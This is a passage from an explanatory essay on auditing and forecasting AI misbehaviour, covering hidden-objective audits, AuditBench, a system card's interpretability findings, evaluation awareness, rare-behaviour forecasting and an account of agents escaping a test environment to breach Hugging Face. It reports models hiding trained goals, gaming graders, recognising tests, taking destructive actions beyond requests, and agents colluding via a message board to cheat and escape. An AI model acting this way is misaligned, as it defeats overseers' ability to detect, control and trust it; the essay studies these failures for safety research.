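Working vectors may be available early in training, however. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from the open model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its initial training, and these could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, and a vector for humour barely worked even at the end. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest forecasting from such early versions of a model so that a developer could stop a bad run early. Changing the initial training data may not prevent emergent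 misalignment, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models trained from scratch on different selections of text, one of which included extra examples of well-behaved AI. Some models behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

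## Audits before release: what internal evidence says about how a model will behave

Developers can't reliably predict what fine-tuning will do, so they search the finished model for problems before releasing it. Researchers can measure how well these audits work by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

### A hidden goal and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing about 50 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the rest, which it had seen only in the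 documents, so it had apparently learned a general goal rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to keep the goal secret.

Four teams then investigated. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the goal. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

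This result is better evidence for giving auditors full access than for interpretability in particular. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. The training data also included documents that described the biases outright, which might not exist for a goal that arose by accident.

### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent in *AuditBench* and compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing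 it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the team counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

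| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work through prompts and don't read activations. They did well only when a second model generated a wide variety of prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, they were no better than ordinary chat.

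Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because the steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them. In the hardest group, models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

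Sometimes the agent failed to use good internal evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed the hint, so the results partly reflect Haiku's limits.

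Real problems could well be harder to find than these. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour tends to leave easily read traces in the activations, but a tendency that develops over all of training may not. The advantage of prompting may not hold for every behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which investigators without access to internals couldn't identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

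### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Developers now examine the internals of their own new models, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals. The company withheld this model from general release because of its hacking skills.

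The team used a sparse autoencoder, persona vectors, similar vectors for emotions, and an activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in English. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details, and trusts its descriptions more when the same concept appears at many tokens.

In one training episode, the model had to do a task without macros. It used them anyway and added a variable that did nothing, called "No_macro_used" and set to "True". Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a "compliance marker" and a trick to mislead automatic checks. A careful reader might have guessed this from the variable's name. Anthropic didn't test whether the internal state caused the behaviour.

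A second case shows more clearly what internals can add. The model had been told not to look at certain records, but it worded a search too broadly and the search returned the answer from them. Features for cheating were inactive when it wrote the search and became active once the answer appeared, which suggests that the search was an honest mistake. The model then submitted the leaked answer and wrote in its reasoning that the margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so detecting this step did not require interpretability.

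Both of these analyses explain something the model had already done. The experiments most relevant to prediction concerned destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the model to delete. The team cut real transcripts off just before such an action and let the model continue. Adding vectors for calm or relaxation made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. Features for rule-breaking encouraged the action in some contexts and discouraged it in others, apparently by making the model more cautious. Seeing such a feature become active is therefore not enough to predict that the model will break a rule.

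Anthropic concluded that the model was exceptionally well aligned in its average behaviour and found no significant evidence that it was pursuing a coherent goal of its own. It judged the overall risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for earlier models, but didn't say how much each kind of evidence contributed to this judgement. Most of the assessment rests on behaviour observed in training transcripts, monitored use by staff, and thousands of simulated conversations. Anthropic used the internal methods mostly to explain incidents and to help estimate how far the tests could be trusted. In a separate risk update, Anthropic (2026) clarified a few days after publication that some of its statements covered only failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

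The first practical trial of this evidence went badly. Before allowing widespread internal use of an early version of the model, Anthropic held a 24-hour review with about a dozen kinds of checks. In one, the team suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The reviewers found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviours were discovered later, when staff were using the model for real work. In one incident, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. The company explains that the AI playing the user in its automated tests struggles to simulate very long work sessions, and that many of the worst behaviours are too rare to appear in a small sample.

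Two months later, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that this model also sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals again indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressions. Anthropic already knew about the pattern and could detect it in the activations, but that had not been enough to remove it.

### When a model recognizes a test

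Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, so their behaviour in tests may not show how they will behave after release. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the activations indicated that the model was considering the possibility of a test.

How much this matters depends on where the recognition occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 29% of tests, spread evenly, they will show a rate of 0.71%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if it recognizes 95% of the tests of one particular kind, those tests will show 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Recognition in Mythos Preview was not spread evenly. It was especially common in scenarios where the model faced being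 shut down, had a lot of autonomy with high stakes, or came across evidence of wrongdoing, and these are the situations safety researchers most want to know about. (Its scores in these scenarios weren't obviously different from its scores in others.)

In real coding sessions at Anthropic, the verbalizer found signs of recognition in only seven of about 2,700 responses, or about 0.3%. In the tests, it found them in 7.6% of responses, and another 9.4% were unclear. The model therefore seems able to tell tests from real sessions at least some of the time. These figures depend on the method, though, because a probe Anthropic built for the same purpose agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

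Researchers can try to correct for a model's recognition that it is being tested by subtracting the directions that represent this recognition from the activations and repeating the tests. With an early version of Mythos Preview, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still behaved better than its predecessor did without the intervention. These results are reassuring, but the team could suppress the directions only so far before the model's output became abnormal, so some recognition may have remained.

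Anthropic considered 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. The issue has persisted in later models. Anthropic noted some "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 and called the rates for Mythos 5 significant.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a test that no model could recognize as a test would miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's automated audit runs 2,300 sessions per model. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, the audit would have a 2% chance of catching it, but the behaviour would occur about ten times in a million sessions of real use.

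Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by getting more information from each test prompt. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred. If researchers sample many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, they can estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one answer shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, although a quick test would record it as safe.

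The method then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They have a reason to expect this curve, because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, allows only a few shapes for the far end of a distribution.

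Here is a made-up example. In a test with 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. Between these two points $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three quarters of its value. The formula says it will fall to three quarters again with every further tenfold increase:

| One prompt in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
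| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |

A developer who expects 100,000 such prompts should therefore expect one of them to work about once in 50 attempts, 20 times as often as any prompt in the test.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000. Their forecasts about misuse, which concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. These forecasts are crude compared with forecasts of a model's loss, but a developer could use them to judge whether to expect a problem. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues also forecast, with reasonable accuracy, how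 often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act.

People can make these forecasts without understanding the model, but they must name the behaviour beforehand, and the prompts in real use must resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users adapt their prompts to the model or put it to new uses. Their forecasts, like those that weapon designers revised after Castle Bravo, are most trustworthy for cases similar to those already tested.

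### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were looking for the answers to their test problems.

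OpenAI already knew several of the relevant facts. In May, agents in training started leaving one another messages on a shared software service, and an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access before the end of the month. In late June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

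OpenAI discovered only after going back through its records that, during training, agents had increasingly cheated and probed the computers they were running on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. It also found that the test set of 898 problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved problems made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved problem was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

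The model's size was not a warning sign. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the research model mainly responsible for the incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role. The agents' setup mattered a great deal. In a later test, OpenAI found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

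OpenAI established these causes by reviewing the models' written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of runs. It did not use activations, so the incident can't show whether internal methods would have predicted the attack. The written reasoning was informative because the models openly stated in it that they were trying to deceive the automatic graders. The incident does show that OpenAI had useful evidence before July that it hadn't yet examined.

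The outside investigation was narrower. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two people from METR, an organization that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks in which the behaviour developed. According to The Decoder, METR would like a broader inquiry after such incidents to examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly. This could take weeks or months.

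### Many agents over many hours

Each method in this section examines one model, usually in one conversation. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments took part in the unsanctioned exchanges in July. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on every problem in the test, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it.

When agents can communicate, a rare discovery by one can affect them all. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a way out of its environment. If 1,200 agents work separately, about one will probably escape. If they can share what they find, there is a 70% chance that all of them can escape, because only one needs to discover the way out. Jones and colleagues calculate the total risk from a set of prompts by multiplying the chances that each prompt does no harm, which is correct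 only if the outcomes are independent.

Running an agent for longer has a similar effect. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step has a 39% chance of doing so within 5,000 steps, even if its behaviour never changes. In practice behaviour does change, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. This was apparently because they rarely gave up, so they turned to forbidden methods once the permitted ones had failed, by which time a short test would have ended.

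The messages also became part of each agent's input. An agent that would never have looked for stolen passwords might find some that another agent had posted, along with instructions for using them. To predict what it would do, an auditor would need to know what the other agents were going to write, which depended on what they had read. The auditor could not learn this from one agent's weights, even with complete knowledge of them. Monitoring the agent's activations might not help either, since an agent that reads a note and passes on a file may show nothing alarming, even if the group is carrying out an attack.

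The messages were easier to inspect than any activation, because the agents wrote them in ordinary language on a system that OpenAI controlled. Staff had seen some of them by late May, but as late as 6 July, the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered.
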